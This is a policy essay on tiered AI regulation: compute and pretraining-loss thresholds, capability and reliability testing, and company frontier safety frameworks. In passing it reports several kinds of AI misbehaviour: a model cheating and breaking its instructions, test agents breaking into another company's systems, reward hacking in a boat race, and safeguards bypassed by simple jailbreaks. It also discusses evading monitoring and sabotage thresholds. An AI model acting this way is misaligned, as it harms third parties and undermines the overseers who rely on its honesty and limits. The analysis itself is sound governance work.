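# Governing AI systems of differing capability under one set of rules

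## Why one rule does not fit all AI systems

A tiered regime for artificial intelligence sorts AI systems into classes and gives each class its own duties. Income tax brackets and the European Union's rules for very large online platforms work in a similar way. AI systems are harder to sort than incomes or platforms because they differ widely and can change within months.

Here, a *model* is the trained network before anyone adds tools, instructions or permissions. A *system* is a model in use, together with its tools, software, permissions and running computation. One model can be part of thousands of systems.

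### The systems in use in late 2026

Some AI models are small and do one job on cheap hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that fits entirely on a phone, so a farmer in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and find out what is wrong with the plant without a signal. The stakes can be high even when a model does only one job, as with the classifier that identifies cancerous tumours in Coglianese and Crum's *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025).

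Kerry and Mishra (2025) write in *The myth of the monolith* that most medical-imaging and self-driving systems run on specialised models rather than general language models, and that a model for protein folding needs quite different tests from one that writes text. They also describe a shift the other way in customer-service chatbots, which increasingly use one general model for the classifying and searching that separate models used to do. So "narrow" often describes a system's job rather than the model it runs on.

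The *frontier*, at the other end, consists of the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. Most of the released ones are closed models, which people can use only through an interface the developer controls. Many of these run as agents, which carry out long tasks by taking one action after another with software tools. *Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, fall between the two ends.

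How far the open-weight models trail has become a much-measured quantity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. (Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. The other 29 are simply the calendar moving on.)

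Other measures give somewhat different figures. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026 (*Open-weight models*). The lag looks longer for cyberattack skills. In October 2026, Barry estimated it at six to seven months by comparing the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed ones (Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

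These comparisons all use released closed models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably larger. For rule-makers, this means that restricting one company's closed model gains a few months. After that, anyone may be able to download a model that is about as capable, and nobody can recall it.

### What goes wrong with a single rule

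A regime maps a system's capability, reliability and use to permissions (what the system may do) and duties (what the people responsible for it must do). *Capability* here means what a system can do when someone runs it well and it tries. *Reliability* means how often it does what it should, which includes staying within its authority. A uniform rule is the special case in which the permissions and duties are the same for every system, whatever its capability, reliability or use.

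To see what that costs, we can compare four rules in a market of 1,000 systems, using invented numbers. Of these systems, 990 are about as dangerous as the cassava app, and ten are agents that can write working cyberattacks. An outside audit before release costs $200,000. Each agent does $50 million of damage on average if nobody audits it, and an audit halves that damage.

| Rule | Cost of audits | Damage that audits would have prevented | Total |
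|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every system | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| Audit no system | none | $250 million | $250 million |
| Audit exactly the ten dangerous ones | $2 million | none | $2 million |
| Audit by an imperfect test that misses two dangerous systems and catches 50 harmless ones | $11.6 million | $50 million | $61.6 million |

The strict rule costs $198 million for audits of systems where an audit has nothing to prevent. The table omits its worst effect, which is that the maker of a free app for farmers would more likely withdraw the app than pay $200,000. The lax rule requires no audits and prevents none of the damage. Even fairly inaccurate sorting costs less than either rule, but a test that missed eight of the ten dangerous agents would cost slightly more than auditing every system. On these figures, one missed agent costs as much as 125 needless audits, so someone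 who believed them would set the threshold for an audit low and accept many false alarms. Someone who thought the damage estimate was inflated would set it higher, and much of the argument about AI rules is a disagreement over that estimate.

GLM-5.3 is a real example of the lax error. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and chose to give it only to trusted defenders. That choice did not bind other developers, and about five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai's model had similar abilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so one might discount their judgement of its safeguards, but others have also demonstrated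 the capability. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their own systems, which is one reason a ban on the capability would do some harm.

### Why the mapping is hard to write down

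A rule for AI systems has a purpose, such as preventing AI from helping with serious attacks, but officials cannot directly observe which systems are dangerous. The rule therefore relies on something they can observe, called a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the term *governance misspecification* for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

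The article takes the idea from technical AI safety, where a well-known example comes from a boat-racing game. Researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win the race but rewarded it for points. The agent learned to score more by driving in circles, collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats, without ever finishing the course.

Rules can go wrong by being overinclusive or underinclusive, terms the article takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. An overinclusive rule covers things its purpose gives no reason to cover, and an underinclusive rule leaves out things it ought to cover. Suppose a park bans vehicles only to keep diesel fumes away from visitors. The ban is overinclusive because many vehicles give off no diesel fumes. If the purpose were to stop loud music, the same ban would be underinclusive because most loudspeakers are not attached to a vehicle.

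In 2011, Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. It defined an autonomous vehicle partly by its use of artificial intelligence to drive without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this definition also covered cars with automatic collision avoidance, which was already common in new cars. Legislators had to repeal the law and write another to avoid more or less banning new cars.

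A proxy can also work at first and become less useful over time. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines able to exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept passing the threshold, so the government kept raising it, three times in 2000 alone, until it reached 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure. By then the threshold hardly mattered, since a buyer could link cheap unrestricted machines into a cluster faster than most supercomputers, but the controls stayed in force until 2006. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts a similar decline for rules based on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (FLOP for short), because as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, a fixed threshold covers more harmless models while dangerous ones fall below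 it.

Legislating a purpose directly, instead of using a proxy for it, sometimes works. American antitrust law, for example, rests on a statute that outlaws contracts in restraint of trade. But "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. Coglianese and Crum offer a middle course for AI. They doubt that regulators could ever know enough to dictate how developers must build general-purpose models, and they prefer management-based regulation, under which firms must find and manage the risks of their own products. Even if this is a single rule for everybody, someone would have to decide how much risk management is enough for a leaf classifier and how much for an agent that can attack networks. That decision would sort systems into tiers, even if the law didn't call them that.

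Even a good proxy would leave two further difficulties. First, most risks rise gradually but a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so two nearly identical systems can fall on opposite sides of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts this as unavoidable with thresholds, and treats a useful one as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Second, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has yet defined "acceptable" risk in measurable terms. Without such a definition, it is hard to tell whether a proxy still serves its purpose.

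### Capability, reliability and the object of a rule

An AI system's capability and reliability vary separately, so describing systems as more or less "advanced" conflates the two. All four combinations of high and low are familiar. For example, a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes and almost never makes a mistake has low capability and high reliability. A shop's chatbot that gets the opening hours wrong one time in five is low in both. A coding agent that does several days of skilled work and uses only the files its owner gave it access to is high in both.

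GLM-5.3 seems to belong to the remaining kind, highly capable and unreliable. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out difficult multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, found that it broke its instructions. A correct answer from such a system is weak evidence that it used permitted methods.

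A more capable AI system is not necessarily more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) compared models from a 24-month span on two sets of agent tasks. Capability rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on one set of tasks and almost none on the other, even among the newest models. Larger models were often *less* consistent than smaller ones. The study does not cover the current generation of models and used only two sets of tasks, but it is reason enough not to infer reliability from a capability score. High capability and low reliability also call for different rules, since a very capable system may need limits on who can use it, while an unreliable one may need a person to approve its actions.

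Rule-makers must also decide whether a rule applies to the model, the system, the developer or the use. Coglianese and Crum illustrate the difference with a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. The restaurant then lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, where a wrong answer could kill someone.

Under a rule on the model, nothing has changed, because the network is the same. Under a rule on the system, the answer depends on whether new instructions or a link to the ingredient list count as a change. A rule on the developer must specify whether it means the laboratory that trained the model or the small firm that sold the ordering software. A rule on the use covers the change exactly, provided that somebody tells the regulator about it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to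 AI Governance* uses cases like this to argue that small models in sensitive settings can do at least as much harm as large ones. That is a good argument for regulating use, but a weaker one for regulating only use, since a user of GLM-5.3 who intends an attack will not register that purpose.

### The 2023 debate over tiers

Most of these choices were already under discussion in late 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI had just created two tiers of models, the Spanish presidency of the EU Council saw tiers as a route to compromise on the AI Act, and open-source groups were asking for them too. That November, *Drawing Lines*, written by Bommasani at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, set out four possible bases for a tier: who the developer is, what resources went into the model, how it performs in evaluations, and what impact it has on society. He rejected the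 first because young companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were building the most influential models. He warned against relying on training compute alone. He considered evaluations promising but immature, having helped design a leading benchmark himself. He favoured impact, following the model of the EU's platform rules, which reserve their strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

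Bommasani conceded that a model's impact shows up only after release, and that nobody could track which products depended on which models. He proposed that makers of high-risk systems declare which models those systems use, much as scientific papers cite earlier work. The delay in seeing impact looks more serious now than it did then. Once an open-weight model can write working attacks, by the time anyone has counted its users, it is too late to withdraw the model. The EU combined four tiers that depend mainly on use with a separate compute threshold for general-purpose models.

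### The working parts of a tiered regime

Any such regime needs a *trigger*, the measurable condition that puts a system or developer into a *tier*, a class whose members carry the same duties. The trigger may be an amount of training compute or a *capability threshold*, a stated ability that brings stricter duties once a model has it, such as being able to materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing for an ability depends on *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the most a model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The regime then has to decide how to combine its measurements to assign tiers, and what duties each tier carries. It needs a procedure for *reclassification*, which moves a system to another tier after the system, its use or the world has changed. It also has to deal with systems that people build out of other systems,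 and with *non-model gains*, increases in capability from outside the base model, such as more computation when the system runs, better tools or special data. Somebody must also check that each system is in the right tier, with enough access to find out and enough authority to move it.

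## Sorting models by how they were trained

Before anyone has tested a model, a regulator can know little about it except how its developer is training it. This is a large part of why training compute became a popular trigger for regulation. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that, as of early 2025, governments writing frontier AI laws, from Washington and Brussels to Beijing, were largely assuming that larger training runs lead to more capable models. The thresholds that recur in laws and bills are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

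### How to count the arithmetic

Nobody has to count the operations one at a time, because for a language model a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

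Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training would take 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 800 billion parameters in total but used only 100 billion for each token, an official who put the larger number into the formula would get 7.2 × 10^25 and place the model in the wrong tier.

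The same figure can also be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the length of the run. With 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and reach 40% of that, the run in the example would take 26 days. If the developer kept those chips busy on the model for two months, its declaration was incomplete.

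A count of the operations used to train a model might well leave out those used after *pretraining*, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine the model, largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks such as writing code and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A model that used 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) in pretraining would cross a threshold of 10^25 if post-training used more than another 10^24, so a rule has to specify whether post-training counts. It also has to specify what happens when a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, since the small model then benefits from the computation used to train the large one. Finally, the rule has to define "operation", because chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster but less precise, and a plain count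 treats the two alike.

A regulator can settle these matters with careful definitions, and a compute threshold then has considerable advantages. Developers have to reserve chips before a training run, so they know roughly how much compute it will need, and duties can begin before a dangerous model exists. The count doesn't depend on an evaluator's skill, and it is easy to check, at least when the developer is honest and keeps good records. The makers of the cassava app could multiply three numbers, find that they were far below the threshold and carry on with their work.

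Compute is well suited to a first filter, a simple test that decides which models need a more demanding one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds in general, with FLOP as one example, as "often imperfect but necessary tools", and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as adjust the number.

Missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than conducting a needless audit, so the most important question about any compute threshold is which models fall below it.

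### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Some had used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms. He clarified that the figure includes post-training, and so covers reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

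Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. According to Our World in Data, this is the highest figure in Epoch's database. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover GPT-6 Astra but not most of that year's Claude models.

McCandlish did not name the models. In backslashN's thread, a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and guesses that the ones below it include several versions of Opus. If he is right, the threshold would catch the strongest Claude models but miss very capable ones just behind them, which is a smaller gap than the headline suggests.

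The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also an outsider's estimate, and such estimates can be well off. Nesov had earlier put the first training run of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26. If those models really used less than 10^26, he was at least three times too high. Epoch AI lists 1,102 models as notable, and about half have no compute figure at all, including many of the newest leading ones. Outsiders can't apply the formula when the laboratories keep the parameters and token counts secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic would pay a competitive price for its disclosure and thought the issue important enough to justify it. (The disclosure also flatters Anthropic, which comes out of it looking efficient, but it supports a rule that would bind the company more tightly.)

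A legal duty to report compute would fill these gaps if somebody could verify the reports. It would not help with the other difficulty McCandlish raised, that the meaning of a given amount of compute keeps changing.

### How better algorithms wear a threshold down

Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If a law's threshold stayed at 10^26, a developer could after two years match today's borderline model with about a ninth of the compute that triggers any duty.

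The threefold rate is a plausible assumption. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 by themselves cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train could now take 10^26. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

The compute used to train notable models has grown by an average of roughly 4.3 times a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A fixed compute threshold therefore ends up both covering models it shouldn't and missing models it should cover. The old American export controls on supercomputers had the same problem.

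Compute still matters. McCandlish continues to regard it as an important foundation of AI research, and a developer that uses ten times as much compute with the same algorithms and data can expect a better model. But the link between a particular amount of compute and a particular ability weakens over time, and it weakens fastest for the developers with the best algorithms.

### The dispute over 10^25

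Anthropic favors lowering the compute threshold. When it supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He can't see their training figures, but the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. He considers that reasonable, and the position is at least consistent, since compute thresholds tend to miss efficient developers. He also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of single training runs.

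On October 17, 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that, as written, it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

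We can estimate how long "eventually" is for a start-up whose largest training run today uses 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the proposed threshold. We assume that its runs grow 4.3-fold a year, like those of the average notable model, and, as before, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years from now | Compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today | Start-up's largest run |
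|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^25 |

Sacks is right about the direction. This start-up would cross 10^25 after about 19 months without ever coming close to the frontier. But about three months later, it could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the start-up could build such models for more than a year before the law applied to it.

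Whether covering the start-up would be a mistake depends on what the threshold is for. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is about as dangerous in a small company's hands as in a large one's, and the existence of better models doesn't make it safe. A threshold meant mainly for dangers like this should fall as algorithms improve, even though it will cover more companies. Other dangers are new and come only from the most capable models. By the time a start-up reaches the same level, the leading developers may have found the problems and defenders may have adapted, so a threshold meant mainly for these dangers should rise with the frontier. Anthropic's lower number fits the first purpose and Sacks's phrase fits the second, but no single threshold can serve both for long.

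The lower threshold would also become outdated. On the same assumption, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 after about 25 months, so a tenfold cut would keep the threshold effective for roughly two more years. Legislators would then have to cut it again or change the measure, and each cut would cover more models that nobody worries about.

How much this hurts start-ups depends on what the duties cost. Few would mind reporting their parameter and token counts, but more would object to a $200,000 audit. Restricting the rule to large developers would also protect start-ups, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

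### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

Another way to avoid the erosion is to measure what training achieved instead of what went into it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training.

To calculate the loss, take each token in the text, find the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, and reverse the sign. The loss is the average over all the tokens:

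loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ)

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *q* is the probability that the model gave to one of them. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, which is why people also call the loss "log-perplexity". A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Lower is better.

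Pachocki argues for sorting models by loss, a measure of how badly they predict, because he thinks that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. If AI's abilities do come from prediction, a model's loss should tell us more about them than the amount of compute used to train it. For a regulator, the main advantage of loss is that it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. When a laboratory learns to train an equally good predictor with a third of the compute, the FLOP count drops but the loss stays the same.

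He published OpenAI's figures and expected "further transformative capabilities" once loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. The proposal is meant to pace development, but loss could also be used to sort models, with stricter duties for any model whose loss is below a given value.

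The pretraining loss figures, which attracted much attention, cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and a little over one at the new.

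The break's meaning for capability is less clear, because two composite indices, which combine many tests into one score, show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR put forward on December 5, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how much they benefit from additional output tokens, such as when they reason at length before answering. That affects their test scores but not their loss, which measures how well they predict one token at a time. For now, regulators would conclude that something changed sharply in February 2026 if they relied on loss, but not if they relied on the indices.

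Loss also seems not to have reflected an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's loss was still falling at its old, slow pace when the first of these models appeared.

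### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees serious problems with basing a limit on it.

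The most basic is that pretraining loss can't register what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets out Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by more than 15 points in score. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

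The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that the index infers a single ability score from a model's results on many benchmarks, and that Anthropic added hundreds more, most of them private. The scores are therefore hard for outsiders to check and not comparable with Epoch's public ones. But Kaplan's point depends only on how the models rank within one index, and the gaps between them are large.

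Kaplan's next objection is that developers could cheat. A developer facing a limit on loss wants its model's loss to look worse than it should, and Kaplan thinks that changes to the training set-up or the evaluation format could achieve this with almost no reduction in real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Whenever the test text contains a Z, the model gives the correct token a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Some changes would also be hard to classify. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good engineering reasons and spoil the measure by accident.

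Kaplan also worries that capping pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. As evidence, he says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents (凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). This objection is stronger against a cap than against a tier, because a company that can cross the line by taking on extra duties may choose to do so instead of looking for another route.

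A FLOP count that includes post-training rises with every hour of reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. But the count falls when better algorithms let a developer train an equally good predictor with less compute, while the loss stays the same. A regime could therefore look more closely at any model that crosses either a compute threshold or a loss threshold. This would flag more harmless models than using one threshold, and it would still miss gains that come from using more compute when a model runs.

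### Comparing loss between developers

Pachocki wants a number that works across laboratories, but each laboratory currently tests on its own code, so Kaplan thinks people can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves, not their values.

Measuring loss per token makes the problem worse. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. Only the second model has passed a limit of 0.70, even though both predict the passage equally well.

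This is easy to fix by dividing by characters instead of tokens. Both models then score 0.2. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could quite easily make a shared dataset for testing all the frontier companies' models. The third party would have to keep the dataset private, because a model that had trained on the text would predict it unusually well.

Even in a perfectly fair comparison, the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the correct answer 99% on nine questions and 10% on the last, so it gets one wrong but has an average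 loss of 0.24. Such cases may matter little over a large body of text, and the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is better evidence that loss does not always track ability in practice.

### Whether a limit on loss would be worth having

Larsen and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and want AI development to slow down. They assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies don't train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that this limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing development.

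Besides gaming, they worry about "overhang". If companies may not train better predictors but may keep inventing better algorithms, unused ideas will pile up. Someone could steal these ideas, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ends or it decides to break its promise, and quickly return to near the old trend. They would like the proposal much better if it also restrained research on algorithms. They also think post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even smarter systems despite the limit.

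They support Pachocki's proposal anyway. They think omitting reinforcement learning makes it incomplete but not harmful, and that a first agreed standard could be improved as people noticed its faults. This seems right if companies treat the limit as one rule among several. The proposal would not be worth adopting if the limit replaced a better rule, but they consider that possibility and judge that the benefit of having any standard at all outweighs it. The proposal also doesn't name an adjudicator, and they support it only if a reasonable third party takes that role.

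Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a new model before using frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI. None of the added measures can be taken from a training plan. For example, someone has to train a model before they can test whether it can evade monitoring.

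## Sorting systems by tested capability and reliability

Once a model exists, evaluators can test what it does instead of guessing from how its developer trained it. A single success can show that a system has a capability, but it is almost no evidence of how reliable the system is.

### From a named harm to a decision

To design a capability test, evaluators choose a harm serious enough to justify special rules, work out what a model would have to be able to do to cause it, and set that ability as a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, defines its critical thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. The evaluators then build tasks that require the ability, elicit the model's best performance, and compare the results with the threshold. Finally, someone decides what the comparison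 means for the model's development and release.

OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. The harm was a severe cyberattack, and the threshold was called Critical. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

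The first tasks came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that were not yet publicly known. OpenAI ran the tests with the access it gives to approved defenders, which is sensible because testing the ordinary version would have measured Astra's refusals as well as its abilities.

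Even a perfect score on known flaws in one piece of software doesn't show that a model can find unknown flaws in many programs, so experts led further tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that could take over a computer when its browser opened an HTML file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. That conclusion took some judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

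OpenAI had started to act before it reached that conclusion. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. From then on it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Another reason for caution was that agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

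### What the companies' thresholds require

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the April version of Google's framework set thresholds for several dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying to Astra, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, lists what reaching High triggers for each danger.

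| Danger | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background: misuse filters, access controls and security. Standing in for world-leading specialists: similar protections over more uses | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale: stronger security, and a safety case before release | High: security controls, and misuse safeguards before release |
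| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale: the same duties | High: the same duties, and probably safeguards against misbehaviour in large-scale internal use. Critical: safeguards during development |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress: ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs and outside review | Substantially faster AI progress, or automating any AI research team at Google: still stronger security, and a safety case | High: security controls |
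| Undermining human control | Plausible sabotage by systems with extensive access: published risk reports | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out serious loss of control: periodic risk assessments | Not one of the three main categories |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Evaluators could test Anthropic's first weapons threshold fairly directly, by giving people with science degrees harmless stand-in tasks and comparing those who have the model's help with those who don't. Google's threshold is harder to test as worded, because expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well defences work. Someone has to estimate both before a test result can show whether a model has reached the threshold.

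A model's measured risk also depends on what it is compared with. Google measures how much a model helps relative to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons seems to assume a world with only the best models of 2023. If they compared each new model with whatever people can already download, it would seem to add very little, and the threshold would lose its effect as dangerous models spread. However, when Google later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that another public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. Now that anyone can download a model like GLM-5.3, that clause could allow Google to accept a lot of risk.

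Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. A safety margin belongs here because models improve between tests.

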